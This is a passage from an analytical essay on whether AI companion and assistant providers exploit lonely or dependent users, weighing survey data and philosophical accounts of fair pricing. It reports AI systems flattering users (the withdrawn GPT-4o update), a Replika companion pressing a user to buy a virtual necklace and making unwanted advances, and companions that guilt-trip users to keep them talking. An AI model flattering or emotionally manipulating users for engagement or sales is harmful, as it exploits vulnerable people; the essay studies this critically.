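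Goodin holds that how someone became vulnerable makes no difference to another person's responsibility toward them. Rogers and colleagues side with the philosopher Eva Kittay, who thinks the history often affects who is responsible and what they should do. For AI products, the history matters at least as evidence. A company that found a customer already lonely can say that it sells what he was looking for, but it can't say this about a need it created.

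One shortcut is to label whole groups as vulnerable. Rogers and colleagues describe how the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement on research ethics, did this with the poor, the very ill and people in institutions, among others. Critics have found such labels both too narrow and too broad, and labels for AI users could have the same faults. A provider that protects only children and people in crisis will overlook a healthy adult who can't bear to lose his AI companion. But treating everyone who confides in a chatbot as helpless would be insulting and mostly wrong, since more than a third of the "companion users" in the Elon University survey said they wouldn't miss it at all.

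### Loneliness

Rogers and colleagues think people must meet complex social needs, including friendship, to flourish. The number of users who come to AI with that need unmet depends heavily on the product. In the Elon survey, a little over 5% of American adult internet users had turned to AI when lonely.

The share is far higher among committed users of companion apps. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Ninety percent counted as lonely on a standard scale, and 43% as severely or very severely lonely. The 90% figure is less striking than it sounds because it includes moderate loneliness, which is common among students. The 43% figure is harder to discount, although the respondents were volunteers and the survey predates today's much more fluent chatbots.

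A provider of a dedicated companion app should therefore assume that many of its regular users are lonely. A provider of a general assistant can't assume this about its typical user, but with a billion users, even a small percentage means millions of lonely people. Neither figure shows that the product caused the loneliness or made it worse, and trials have had conflicting results on that question.

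### Biases in how people judge

Almost every user has certain weaknesses, such as the tendency to read a mind into fluent language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. They argue that people may respond to a machine as if it had a human mind even when they know it is a machine. That would make the bias an inherent vulnerability, which a company could rely on without looking for susceptible customers.

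People also like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, flattering replies about a personal conflict made people more certain they were right and less willing to make peace. Participants still rated these replies as better, trusted them more and were more inclined to use the model again. The last result matters most here because a provider earns money when people come back.

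The bias can shape a product without anyone deciding that it should. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company explained that it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded pleasant answers and may have weakened the safeguards against flattery.

A bias counts as a vulnerability to exploitation only if it gives someone else power over how well the person fares. Enjoying a compliment about a birthday poem does little harm, but a man who stays estranged from his brother because a chatbot keeps telling him he did nothing wrong has lost something important. Another common bias, misjudging how much one will use a product, costs people money directly.

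### Dependence

Dependence is a state in which a person would lose a lot by stopping or switching. It is easiest to see when a product disappears. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5, and many users protested that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

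*"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found two kinds of loss. Some people had bonded with GPT-4o as a companion, while others had built their work around it and found that their routines no longer functioned. The posts can't show how common either loss was, since people who didn't care had no reason to write.

In October 2025, OpenAI published a broader estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. The Elon survey suggests a larger number, if one counts everyone who said they would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters. They were 24% of the companion users surveyed, or roughly one in fifteen American adult internet users. The two figures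 differ partly because OpenAI looked for signs of attachment in conversations, while the survey asked people whether they would miss talking to AI.

Practical dependence can involve lost skills. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students with no chatbot, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers improved even more in practice and did about as well in the exam as those who had no chatbot.

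The students needed help from the start, but the ordinary chatbot left them needing it more. The second version shows that this was avoidable. That doesn't mean the first version exploited anyone, because the students paid nothing and the researchers, who ran the trial to study the chatbots' effects, had nothing to gain from keeping them weak at mathematics.

A user whose assistant remembers her projects, health and family would also have a lot to explain again if she switched to another. ChatGPT lets people download their history, which helps with facts and files. A user who is attached to a particular character gets much less from the download, because a transcript doesn't reproduce the character.

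### Would the provider earn less if the vulnerability went away?

Once the vulnerability is clear, the test for whether the provider gains from it is whether the provider would earn less from that user if the vulnerability disappeared and everything else stayed the same. A company is earning money from a subscriber's loneliness if he would cancel after making friends, but not if he would keep paying because he enjoys making up stories with his AI companion.

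The test doesn't show whether the gain is wrong. Dentists would earn less if nobody had toothache, but nobody thinks every filling is exploitative. Valdman argues in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* that even a duty not to take advantage of vulnerabilities can't fully explain why exploitation is wrong. He thinks the deepest wrong is extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. So a positive result is a reason to examine the terms, and a negative result ends the inquiry into that vulnerability.

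One way to trace the provider's gain to a vulnerability is to estimate how much less the provider would earn without it. The widow whose companion imitated her late husband paid $15 a month before the company raised the price to $300. If she no longer feared losing him a second time, she might still pay $15 for the pleasure of the conversations, but the other $285 depends on that fear.

An investigator can also learn from the answer what the provider has reason to want. A dentist who charges for each filling has some reason to neglect prevention, though professional rules and conscience usually stop him. A companion provider whose revenue falls when users find human company has a similar reason not to help them find it. The provider may not act on this incentive, but knowing about it helps an investigator choose which design decisions to examine.

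The provider's records contain most of the evidence that would settle the matter. They could show whether lonely users spend more than others with similar incomes and free time, and what happens to people's spending when their lives improve. Outsiders usually have to rely on how a product charges its users.

### Paid intimacy on Replika

Replika charged users for closeness with its AI companion. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had shared on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. At first, only premium subscribers had access to erotic role-play, one of the app's most popular features. A growing number of users complained of unwanted sexual advances from the companion, including users who saw it as just a friend. The company shut the feature down in early 2023 and restored it for selected users a month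 later.

Zhang and colleagues report that the companion also encouraged users to buy it virtual outfits, subscribe to premium features and upgrade to more advanced relationship tiers. In one exchange, a user who had just changed the companion's outfit didn't have enough coins for a necklace. The companion asked for one anyway, and the user promised to try.

The test gives different results for these sales. Many adults will pay for erotic entertainment without being lonely or attached to anyone, so the provider would have kept much of that income if its users had stopped being lonely. Paying to become a chatbot's "partner" is more likely to depend on loneliness, but some subscribers surely saw it as part of a game. The necklace is the clearest case, because a virtual necklace is nearly worthless to someone who doesn't care what the companion wants. Without the attachment, there would probably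 have been no sale.

The study can't show how often this happened. Its manipulation category covers 365 excerpts, about 1% of the total, and includes much besides sales talk. People also tend to share conversations that moved or upset them, and few would post a routine request to buy a hat. The study does show that the app used users' affection to sell things, and the app's design had encouraged that affection.

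### Advertising in general assistants

The provider's gain from advertising is harder to trace, because someone other than the user pays. If a person planning a holiday asks ChatGPT about tents and sees an advertisement for one, the revenue comes from an ordinary want. But a loan advertisement shown to someone who describes falling behind on the rent makes money from her financial trouble. The same system can produce both, so the test has to be applied to each kind of advertisement separately.

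OpenAI's rules prevent one direct way of earning revenue from users' distress. When the company announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said that advertisements would not appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. But a rule about where advertisements appear leaves open what information is used to select them, and loneliness often comes up in conversations about something else, such as cooking for one.

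Other companies have made different choices. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram, with exceptions for subjects such as religion and health. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising.

The provider can also gain from a vulnerability indirectly. Someone who talks to an assistant for three hours every night because he has nobody else will see more advertisements than someone who asks it two questions a day. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but it would still earn less from this man if he had company in the evenings.

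So far, ChatGPT's advertising revenue is small for each user: $1 billion a year spread over more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar each. A user who brought in twenty times the average would be worth under $20 a year, about the price of two months of Character.AI's paid plan. Advertising is therefore currently a weak basis for saying that ChatGPT exploits lonely users, but the incentive will grow with the revenue.

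*Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* assesses advertising-funded media by whether the market tends to cause extreme harm and whether it depends on people's weakened agency (a reduced ability to choose for themselves). The second standard is close to the tracing test but applies to a whole market. The paper raises concerns on both counts about services such as Facebook and YouTube, and recommends regulating them like other harmful, addictive products. Assistants differ from these services in that people often open them to get a task done and then leave.

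### Subscriptions that go unused

Gyms provide the best evidence on how companies profit when customers misjudge how much they will use a service. For *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract paid more than $70 a month and went 4.3 times a month on average, or over $17 a visit, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Over their whole membership they lost about $600 on average by choosing the wrong contract.

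The method is simple enough to use elsewhere. It compares what people paid with what the same use would have cost under the cheapest plan available to them. It is harder to show that they made a mistake, since some people like a flat fee because it spares them from thinking about each visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier also found that people they surveyed expected to go more than twice as often as members actually went, and that members who stopped going took more than two months on average to cancel, paying $187 for nothing in the meantime. From this, the economists concluded that people were overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency.

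AI subscriptions work similarly. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for an assistant, uses it heavily for two weeks, and then asks so little that the free version would do. If she forgets to cancel for six months, she wastes about $120. The provider gains even more from her inactivity than a gym would, because it has to pay for the computing power used for every answer. It would have earned less if she had predicted her use correctly, so the test is positive.

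The vulnerability is mild, however. Her mistake gives the provider little power over her life, and she can correct it in a few minutes once she notices. Calling this exploitation is more plausible if the provider can see that she has stopped using the service and makes it tedious to cancel. To find out how common such cases are, an investigator would need each subscriber's monthly usage data, which the provider already has.

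Whether a provider profits from a lonely man's attachment to its assistant can depend on how it makes money. A provider that charges a flat fee makes the most from subscribers who don't use the assistant, and may lose money on a man who talks to it all night. A provider that charges by the message or shows advertisements makes more the longer he talks.

### Gaining from a user while losing money overall

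Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't settle whether the company gained from its users' vulnerabilities, because the tracing test concerns particular users, not the company's accounts. Vrousalis's 2013 definition of exploitation might seem to conflict with this, since it describes exploitation as extracting a "net benefit", which he explains as an increase in the exploiter's overall well-being.

A provider gains from a user if it is better off than it would have been without him. If a subscriber paid $9.99 a month and cost $4 to serve, the company gained $5.99 a month from him, even though it failed because such gains didn't cover its other costs.

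The sale of the company may even have turned some unprofitable free users into a source of gain. In early December 2026 a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The sale includes adult users' data. A bidder presumably pays more for users who are likely to stay, such as people who can't face losing a character. Some of the price may therefore reflect their attachment, even though the money will go largely to creditors and the company was once worth over $1 billion.

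### Whether the case against addictive social media carries over

The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez have made the most detailed argument that a digital product, in their case social media, exploits its users by creating the need it profits from. Building on Wood, they hold that a company wrongfully exploits people when it takes advantage of their vulnerability for its own ends in a way that disrespects them. They consider addictive social media a clearer case of exploitation than sweatshops or price gouging, because addiction leaves its victims worse off.

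They identify two vulnerabilities. One is the craving that addiction causes, which a platform profits from much as a drug dealer does. The other is that the internet is hard to avoid. A recovering gambler can stay away from casinos, but someone who has given up social media still needs a phone and a computer, and these can bring the craving back.

The disrespect lies in the platforms' algorithms, which learn from each person's behaviour what will hold that person longest, so that users supply the means of their own addiction. Cigarettes, by contrast, don't adapt to the smoker. Bhargava and Velasquez also point out that a platform funded by advertising needs people's time, whereas a tobacco company doesn't mind if its customers throw their cigarettes away, and a streaming service can prosper when subscribers watch little.

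Parts of this fit AI products well. Assistants with a memory adapt to each user, and OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows how users' approval can push a model towards pleasing them. The addictive features that Bhargava and Velasquez discuss include rewards for social approval and the removal of natural stopping points. The companions in Chen and Hiniker's interviews also removed a stopping point by ending nearly every message with a question.

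The argument is weaker where assistants charge a flat fee, since the provider doesn't need long sessions. The argument also requires addiction, which is more than attachment. Bhargava and Velasquez use a definition with six components, including withdrawal, conflict with other parts of life, and relapse after trying to stop. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% doesn't measure these. A man can be very fond of an AI companion and talk to it daily, yet still have a job and friends and not want to stop.

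Companions raise another difficulty. Bhargava and Velasquez answer the objection that social media does a lot of good by arguing that it could do nearly all of that good without the addictive features. People could keep in touch with their friends without endless scrolling. But the warmth and shared memories that make a companion hard to leave are also what people come for, and a provider can't remove them without ruining the product. It can remove the guilt trips and the requests for necklaces. The argument therefore counts against those features and the income they bring in, but not against selling companionship as such.

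It applies best to a companion app that charges by the message or shows advertisements, adjusts its replies to keep each user talking, and has users who have tried to stop using it and failed. It doesn't apply to an accountant who opens an assistant to check a spreadsheet. But people use general assistants for both companionship and work, which makes the second vulnerability worse. A woman who is trying to stop confiding in ChatGPT at night may have to open it the next morning to do her job.

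## Deciding whether the terms are unfair

A provider that profits from its users' loneliness may still offer them fair terms, as a dentist who profits from toothache usually does. Philosophers give a lot of weight to whether the two sides split the benefits fairly. Ferguson (2024) argues in *Exploitation's grounding problem* that they give it too much. But philosophers' main proposals for judging whether a split is fair conflict when applied to the same subscription.

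Suppose a provider spends $5 a month per user to run a companion and charges $45 a month for it. A lonely man would pay up to $105 a month rather than go without it. The deal creates a monthly surplus of $100, which is what the companion is worth to him minus what it costs to supply. He gets $60 of this, because he pays $45 for something worth $105 to him, and the provider gets the other $40. Is $45 too much?

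### Dividing the gain equally

People trade because they value things differently, so equal value is a poor test of whether a trade is fair. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone sells an old television for $75. The seller would have taken $50 and the buyer would have paid $100, so each comes away $25 better off, and neither valuation is the correct one. Equality makes more sense as a rule for dividing the surplus, which this sale splits evenly.

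An equal split of the $100 gain from the companion would give each side $50, at a price of $55. The man pays $10 less than that, so by this standard only the provider could complain that the terms are unfair.

The result is even stranger for the hiker in the desert. Say she values her life at $1 million and the bottle of water is worth almost nothing to the seller. If she pays $1,000, she gets about 99.9% of the surplus. An equal split would require a price of about $500,000, so by this standard the hiker takes advantage of the seller.

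The problem with an equal split is that the fair price rises with the buyer's need. The price is halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation, so every dollar that need adds to the valuation adds 50 cents to the price. If the man's last friend moved away and the companion became worth $205 to him, the provider could fairly charge $105 under this rule.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a more sophisticated rule in 1950. It defines each party's gain as the improvement over having no deal, and selects the split that maximises the product of the two gains. If each extra dollar is worth the same to both sides, the price *p* of the companion should maximise (105 − *p*) × (*p* − 5). At $45 the product is 60 × 40, or 2,400. It peaks at 2,500 when the price is $55, so Nash's rule gives the same answer as equal division.

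The two rules can differ when a person's first few dollars of gain matter more to him than later ones. Suppose the man's utility grows with the square root of his gain, while the provider's still grows in proportion to its gain. The Nash price then rises to about $72, because the Nash rule predicts rational bargaining, and the man accepts a higher price when he has more to lose if the talks fail.

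Nash showed that only his rule meets four conditions, including that the parties leave no gain unclaimed and that people in identical positions get identical shares. The political philosopher Brian Barry added that bargainers would reject any arbitrator who offered them less than they could get by haggling, so an arbitrator acceptable to both would have to set roughly the terms that Nash's rule gives. These are good reasons to think that rational people would settle on the Nash price, but they don't show that the price is fair, because the rule takes the situation before the bargain as given.

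The encyclopedia's example is a tourist who must sell her phone at once because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. With more time she might get $1,000. She would now take as little as $100, and the only buyer she can find will pay up to $200, so the Nash price is $150, a bargain the buyer gets because of the burglary.

A defender of equal division could measure the gains from a different starting point. If the seller of water had a duty to save the hiker, the hiker was already entitled to her life, and the two were dividing only the modest gain from selling a drink. This reply is promising, but it means that nobody can calculate the fair price without deciding what each side was entitled to before the deal.

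### The price in a competitive market

A much older approach is to look at what other buyers pay. In 1695 the philosopher John Locke argued that a merchant may charge more for corn in famine-struck Dunkirk than in Ostend, provided that people can afford it, because the higher price is the going rate in Dunkirk. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100, just because the captain has no choice. The widow's provider did much the same when it raised its price to $300.

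Actual market prices can also be unfair, for example if one firm owns all the anchors. Wertheimer therefore uses the hypothetical price that well-informed buyers and sellers under no special pressure would reach in a competitive market.

If this price is $8 for the companion, covering the $5 running cost plus $3 for development and a normal profit, the man pays $37 too much. The hiker should pay roughly what water costs in a shop, plus something for carrying it into the desert. These results are much more plausible than those of equal division. Competition would stop a firm from charging the man for his loneliness, even if he stayed just as lonely, because a rival would undercut it.

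The $8 is an assumption, and the figure for a real product is hard to estimate. An estimate based only on running costs would be too low. Character.AI charged $9.99 a month for its main paid plan and still ran an unsustainable business, although part of the shortfall presumably came from people who paid nothing. A critic who compared $9.99 with the cost of a few thousand messages would overstate the company's margin.

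Many firms sell companions, but only one sells a companion that remembers the man's past year. It seems better to estimate a competitive price for that companion than to conclude that it has none. If users could take their companion's character and memories to another firm, rivals would compete for attached users as well as new ones, and the price would again be close to $8. The $37 above that is roughly what the provider gains because the man can't take his companion elsewhere.

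Philosophers have objected that neither ignorance nor pressure always makes a price unfair. Universities earn their income from knowing things their students don't. Someone who has forgotten her lunch will pay more than usual for a sandwich, and the seller doesn't wrong her. But most people would object if a rescuer demanded $100,000 from a drowning person. The strength and source of the pressure seem to matter. Loneliness is harder to judge than a missed lunch or drowning, partly because it ranges from a dull weekend to years of isolation.

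Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* quotes a more basic objection from the philosopher Ruth Sample, that Wertheimer doesn't explain why the market price should count as the fair one. A partial answer is that in a competitive market the price doesn't depend on how desperate any particular buyer is. Wertheimer also claims less than Sample's objection suggests. He says only that neither side takes special advantage of the other at the competitive price, and allows that this price may still be unjust all things considered.

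A high margin points to exploitation only when the seller can charge it because of the buyer's vulnerability, so a judge who finds a high margin still has to trace it to the user's need. Without this condition, the standard would condemn too much. Novels, films and software sell for far more than the cost of one more copy because one firm owns the rights, yet few people would say that a novelist exploits her readers. Ferguson's requirement that the exploiter be aware of the wrong would further limit what counts as exploitation.

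In *Needs Exploitation*, Snyder (2008) objects that a competitive price can also be too harsh. In his sweatshop example, so many people need work that the wage would be very low even in a perfectly competitive market. Users could face a similar problem, since a man living on disability benefits may be unable to afford even the competitive price of $8.

Snyder also rejects a test that goes further than Wertheimer's and asks what the parties would agree to in a fully just world. An employer would have to work out how farm subsidies, colonial history and the oppression of women had each affected a particular worker, and guess what she would have demanded without them. The answer would probably be a wage that no factory could pay, and the worker would lose a job she wanted. A provider of AI companions could hardly calculate what its users would pay in a world with better housing, shorter working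 hours and more youth clubs.

### What the user needs

Sample and Snyder start from the needs of the weaker party. They hold that people whose basic needs are unmet have a claim to our help, and that an exploiter treats those needs as a chance to make money.

Snyder explains why workers have this claim against a particular company. Everyone has a general duty to help others reach a decent minimum standard of living, but we can usually choose whom to help and when. This changes once we profit from a particular person. An employer must give up as much of its gain as it reasonably can until its workers reach that minimum.

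Snyder limits the duty in several ways. The duty is greater the more someone depends on the relationship, so a full-time employer owes more than a person who pays a neighbour's child to wash the car. The employer may keep enough to live well and need only give up luxuries. A firm that would go bankrupt if it raised wages doesn't have to raise them, though it should look for cheaper ways to help. Snyder mentions that Levi Strauss used its buying power to provide subsidised healthy food, which improved workers' nutrition more efficiently than a small pay rise would have.

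None of this determines a fair price for the companion. If the man has a good salary, he can pay $45 or even $100 and still meet his material needs, but even $8 may be too much if he is skipping meals to keep the subscription. A judge would also have to consider how much the man relies on the provider for company and whether the provider has profits to spare.

Snyder thinks an employer needn't look after its workers' emotional wellbeing, because their relationship is fairly impersonal, but that closer relationships create wider duties. A company that sells intimacy can't easily claim that its relationship with users is impersonal. It could help users a lot at little expense, for example by offering a reduced rate or designing the companion to encourage a user to ring his sister.

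Meeting basic needs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair deal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two very poor people can trade fairly even though neither can lift the other out of poverty, and one rich person can cheat another over a yacht. The standard is also hard to apply to small purchases. A customer who buys an apple surely doesn't owe the stallholder enough to live on for a day, and the fair price can't depend on how many other apples the stallholder sells.

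These objections are convincing if the standard is meant to detect unfair terms. The standard is better as a guide to which unfair terms matter most. Overcharging a man by $37 is a much more serious wrong if it leaves him unable to heat his home than if he barely notices.

### The price without an earlier wrong

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner compares the actual deal with the one people would have made if nobody had committed an injustice beforehand. On his account, a deal is exploitative when an earlier injustice causes one side to gain more, and the other less, than they otherwise would have.

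*The Paradox of Exploitation* (Ferguson, 2013) illustrates this with a car auction. The seller will accept $500 or more. One bidder would go up to $800 and another up to $1,000, but a thief has stolen the second bidder's wallet, so the first bidder wins the car for $600. Without the theft, the price would have been at least $810. On Steiner's account, the winner has exploited the seller, who received at least $210 less because of the theft, even though the winner had nothing to do with it.

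With the companion, the provider may have committed the wrong. Suppose the companion was originally worth $25 a month to the man, because he spent most evenings with friends. The provider designed it to act hurt whenever he went out, so he stopped going. His friends gave up on him, and the companion is now worth $105 a month to him. Without that wrong, the surplus would have been $20. An equal split would have given each side $10, at a price of $15, so he now pays $30 too much. The equal-split rule seemed to show him getting the better of the provider, but it gives the opposite result when the calculation uses $25 instead of $105.

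He may even be worse off than if he had never met the provider, although he gains from every monthly payment. Suppose the companion's value rose only because he lost his friends. Life without it is now $80 a month worse than it used to be. Life with it is $25 better than his old life without it, but he pays $45, which leaves him $20 a month worse off than before. If a survey asked whether the subscription was worth the money, he would truthfully say yes. (A provider that raised the companion's value from $25 to $105 by improving it would have wronged nobody.)

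Sometimes there is no earlier deal to use for comparison. Ferguson imagines a woman who lives on $100,000 a year from an investment and wouldn't take a job for $40,000 or less. After a thief takes the investment, an employer who usually pays $30,000 hires her for $20,000, knowing that she has no better offer. She wouldn't have worked for him without the theft, so Ferguson compares her options before and after it instead of comparing deals. The theft took away options she preferred, and the employer gained from this. Likewise, a man who would never have wanted a companion if he had kept his friends can complain about losing them, even though there is no earlier price to compare.

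Steiner's own version would cover few AI products. In his framework, only violations of property rights are unjust, which includes theft but probably not a companion that sulks. He also takes people's preferences as given, which suits the case of the man who lost his friends but not that of a user whose tastes the product has changed. The man always preferred his friends to the companion and the companion to being alone, and the provider took away his first choice. The other user would now choose the companion even though his friends are still available.

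We can drop both restrictions and keep the comparison, as in the calculation of the $15. But we must then decide which influences on a person's tastes are wrongful, and philosophers who study manipulation disagree about that. The $25 is also hard to observe unless the provider gives some users a jealous companion and similar users an easygoing one, and records what each group later pays.

### Whether the need must come from an injustice

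On Steiner's account, a man who is lonely only because his wife has died can't complain of exploitation at $45, or even at $104, because there was no injustice. (John Roemer, who applies a related test to whole classes, asks whether they would do better to withdraw from society with a fair share of its property.)

Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Goodin holds that the source of a vulnerability is irrelevant. Matt Zwolinski imagines someone stranded in the desert through her own poor planning, whose rescuer demands everything she owns. He thinks the terms alone make this exploitation. Vrousalis describes a man in a pit whose rescuer will pull him out only if he pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. The man might be there because he turned down cheap insurance, but that doesn't make the offer acceptable.

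Zwolinski also argues that profiting from an injustice isn't always exploitation. If an arsonist burns down a woman's house and a builder charges her the normal price to rebuild it, the builder profits from the crime without exploiting her.

Steiner's defenders have two replies. The first is to count more things as injustice. If justice requires a passer-by to save a drowning woman however she came to be in the water, then one who refuses to save her without payment is threatening to wrong her. This reply works well for rescues but much less well for companion chatbots. No company has a duty to supply a lonely stranger with a chatbot, so refusing to supply one for free isn't an injustice. The company might owe more to someone whose attachment it has encouraged for a year.

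The other reply is to accept that people can't be exploited through a need that is their own fault. The main argument for this is that people tend to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss (moral hazard). Ferguson raised this argument against Goodin's duty to protect the vulnerable, but it counts equally against Sample's and Snyder's view and any other account that ignores how people came to be in need.

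Moral hazard is a serious concern when the need is financial, but it is a weak reason to let providers charge lonely people high prices, because hardly anyone would choose to become lonely to save $37 a month. If the provider's design helped cause the need, making the provider bear some of the cost gives it a reason to prevent the harm, which it can do more easily than anyone else.

A middle position follows Serena Olsaretti in distinguishing what people are responsible for from how severe the consequences of their choices may fairly be. A rescuer might be entitled to charge a reckless hiker more than an unlucky one, but not to take her house. Likewise, a user who spent too much on message credits could owe the bill, but the provider would still be wrong to double its prices once it saw that he couldn't stop.

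A version of Aesop's fable shows how far apart the two sides are. Ant has worked all summer and has food for the winter, while Grasshopper has been lazy and has none. Ant offers to sell him some at a very high price. The philosopher Richard Arneson, who thinks exploitation is always unfair, sees nothing wrong with this, because Ant still ends up with less than he deserves compared with Grasshopper. Vrousalis (2019), in *How exploiters dominate*, assigns numbers to a similar case. If Ant does nothing, he has a welfare of 10 and Grasshopper has 0. If Ant offers a sweatshop contract, they have 11 and 1, and if he offers free shelter, they have 10 and 2. Vrousalis argues that if Ant helps at all, it is wrong to choose the contract over the shelter, however lazy Grasshopper has been.

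The critics seem right that exploitation doesn't require an earlier injustice. Charging the widower $104 because he can't face the evenings alone looks no better than charging the same to a man whose friends the provider drove away. But an earlier wrong by the provider makes the user's complaint more serious, and Steiner's comparison shows what that wrong cost the user.

### Whether a fair price can still exploit

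These are all accounts of what makes a deal unfair. Vrousalis, who defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment, thinks unfairness is the wrong thing to look for, and writes that "there can be fair exploitings".

He explains domination in terms of people's reasons for acting. A doctor has power over her patients, but when things go well they take their medicine because it is good for them. A rambler hands his wallet to a highwayman only because the highwayman has a gun. The highwayman dominates the rambler by making his power the rambler's reason for acting.

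Competition doesn't necessarily prevent exploitation. In another of his examples, two people find a woman at the bottom of a pit. One offers to pull her out if she will work for him for the rest of her life at $1 a day, and the other offers $2. She can choose between them, and either offer is better than staying in the pit, but Vrousalis thinks whoever rescues her on these terms exploits her.

The victim needn't be poor either. A billionaire who knows another billionaire's secret might agree to keep quiet if the other mows his lawn for a year. Vrousalis calls this exploitation too, though far less urgent than a factory worker's. Sample and Snyder would find no unmet basic need in it.

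Whether the company that provides the companion dominates the man depends on why he pays. When he first subscribes, he probably pays because he enjoys the conversations, as he might pay for a film. A year later, he may pay mainly because the company could otherwise take away a character he can't bear to lose. This second reason depends on the company's power over him, whether the price is $8 or $45.

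Vrousalis also requires an unequal exchange, which he measures in hours of work or in effort. Each side's hours include the labour that went into what it hands over. He values average American labour in 2018 at about $70 an hour. At that rate, $45 represents about 39 minutes of work and the $5 service about 4 minutes, so the man gives roughly 35 minutes more work a month than he receives. This figure is rough because it leaves out the work of building the product. If that work were included, the exchange might be nearly equal at $8.

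Arneson objects that using someone's weakness to make money isn't wrong unless the terms are unfair. He describes the only surgeon in a remote region, who finds a deadly cancer in a patient. The patient would give everything he owns for the operation, but she charges him less than a fair price. She makes a good living from people in his position and exploits none of them. A sandwich seller likewise profits from hunger, and nobody minds if the sandwiches are reasonably priced.

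Vrousalis replies that his account doesn't condemn the surgeon, because nothing in the story shows that she treats her patients as servants. He also argues that fairness views make the word "exploitation" redundant. If a woman fleeing persecution hides in a man's boat and lets him row her across a river, she may be taking unfair advantage of him, but she has no power over him, and it would be odd to say she exploits him. He made both replies earlier, in *Exploitation as Domination* (2016), where he also argues that Wertheimer's account is compatible with his own.

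Arneson admits that he has no principle for telling a fair exchange from an unfair one, which is awkward for someone who thinks that exploitation is unfairness. But the surgeon is still a problem for Vrousalis, because whether she dominates the patient seems to depend a great deal on what she charges. If she demanded the patient's house, most people would point to the price before asking why he paid it.

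The lonely man has little reason to complain about a price of $8. He could still object to the company's power over him, since it could raise the price or delete the character at any time. A discount wouldn't remove that objection, but a binding promise not to do either, or a way to move the character elsewhere, might.

### Choosing a benchmark

The verdicts on the $45 subscription are as follows.

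| Account | Benchmark price | Verdict on $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | $55 | He pays $10 too little |
| Nash, with linear utilities | $55 | He pays $10 too little |
| Wertheimer's competitive market | $8 | He pays $37 too much |
| Sample's and Snyder's basic needs | None | Depends on his needs and the provider's means |
| Steiner, widened to count the provider's design as a wrong | $15 | He pays $30 too much |
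| Steiner, if no injustice came first | None | Not exploitation |
| Vrousalis's domination | None | Depends on why he pays |

A company accused of exploitation may answer that its users value the product at far more than they pay for it. This is true of both the $45 subscription and the water in the desert. A user's share of the surplus may be larger because he is more desperate. A judge can use equal division to identify a provider that takes nearly all of the surplus, for instance by charging this man $104, but shouldn't use it to clear anyone.

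The competitive price is the best place to start. It gives plausible results for the hiker and the captain, and a judge can estimate it from costs and rivals' prices without knowing that the man would pay $105. If the provider's own design made him lonelier, the judge should also estimate what he would have paid otherwise. The two benchmarks can give different results. A price of $12 would be slightly too high by Wertheimer's standard but acceptable by Steiner's, so a judge should hesitate to call it exploitation. A price of $45 is far too high by both standards, so the verdict doesn't depend on the exact figures.

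A price change can be even better evidence of unfair terms than the price itself. If a provider raises its price for attached users while its costs and its price for newcomers stay the same, it is almost certainly charging those users more because they are attached. We can conclude this without knowing what the correct price would be.

### When users pay in time and data

Many users of AI assistants pay no money, but the terms can still be unfair to them because they may give up time, attention and personal information.

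The provider receives every dollar the man pays, but an hour he wastes may be worth very little to anyone else. Suppose he switches to a free version of the companion that shows advertisements. Each month he spends three hours on advertisements and on conversations that the app has dragged out. He would rather have spent that time elsewhere, and he values it at $10 an hour. The provider earns $12 from advertisers. He loses time worth $30 to him and the provider gains $12, so $18 of value is lost.

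He still gains more from the free version than from the paid one, $75 a month instead of $60, while the provider's profit falls from $40 to $7. Any rule based only on how the two sides divide the gain would favour the free version. Yet if the provider offered to drop the advertisements and the delaying tactics for $12 a month, he would be $18 a month better off and the provider would lose nothing. A provider that refuses to offer this, or charges $45 for it, imposes a cost on him far larger than what it would give up by removing them.

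Data is harder to price. Joan Robinson and other economists of the early twentieth century held that a worker is exploited if paid less than the value their work adds to production. They applied the same standard to land and capital, so one could try applying it to data. But when a model is trained on conversations from millions of people, one person's conversations add almost nothing to it. By this standard almost any payment would be fair, including none, although the whole collection may be very valuable.

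The standard also has an odd implication, which economists know from wages. The first workers a firm hires add more than later ones who do the same job, so by this standard they would deserve more pay. Early users would also deserve more for their data than later users. Using the average contribution avoids this, but it treats a person who mentions a tent the same as one who describes a bereavement.

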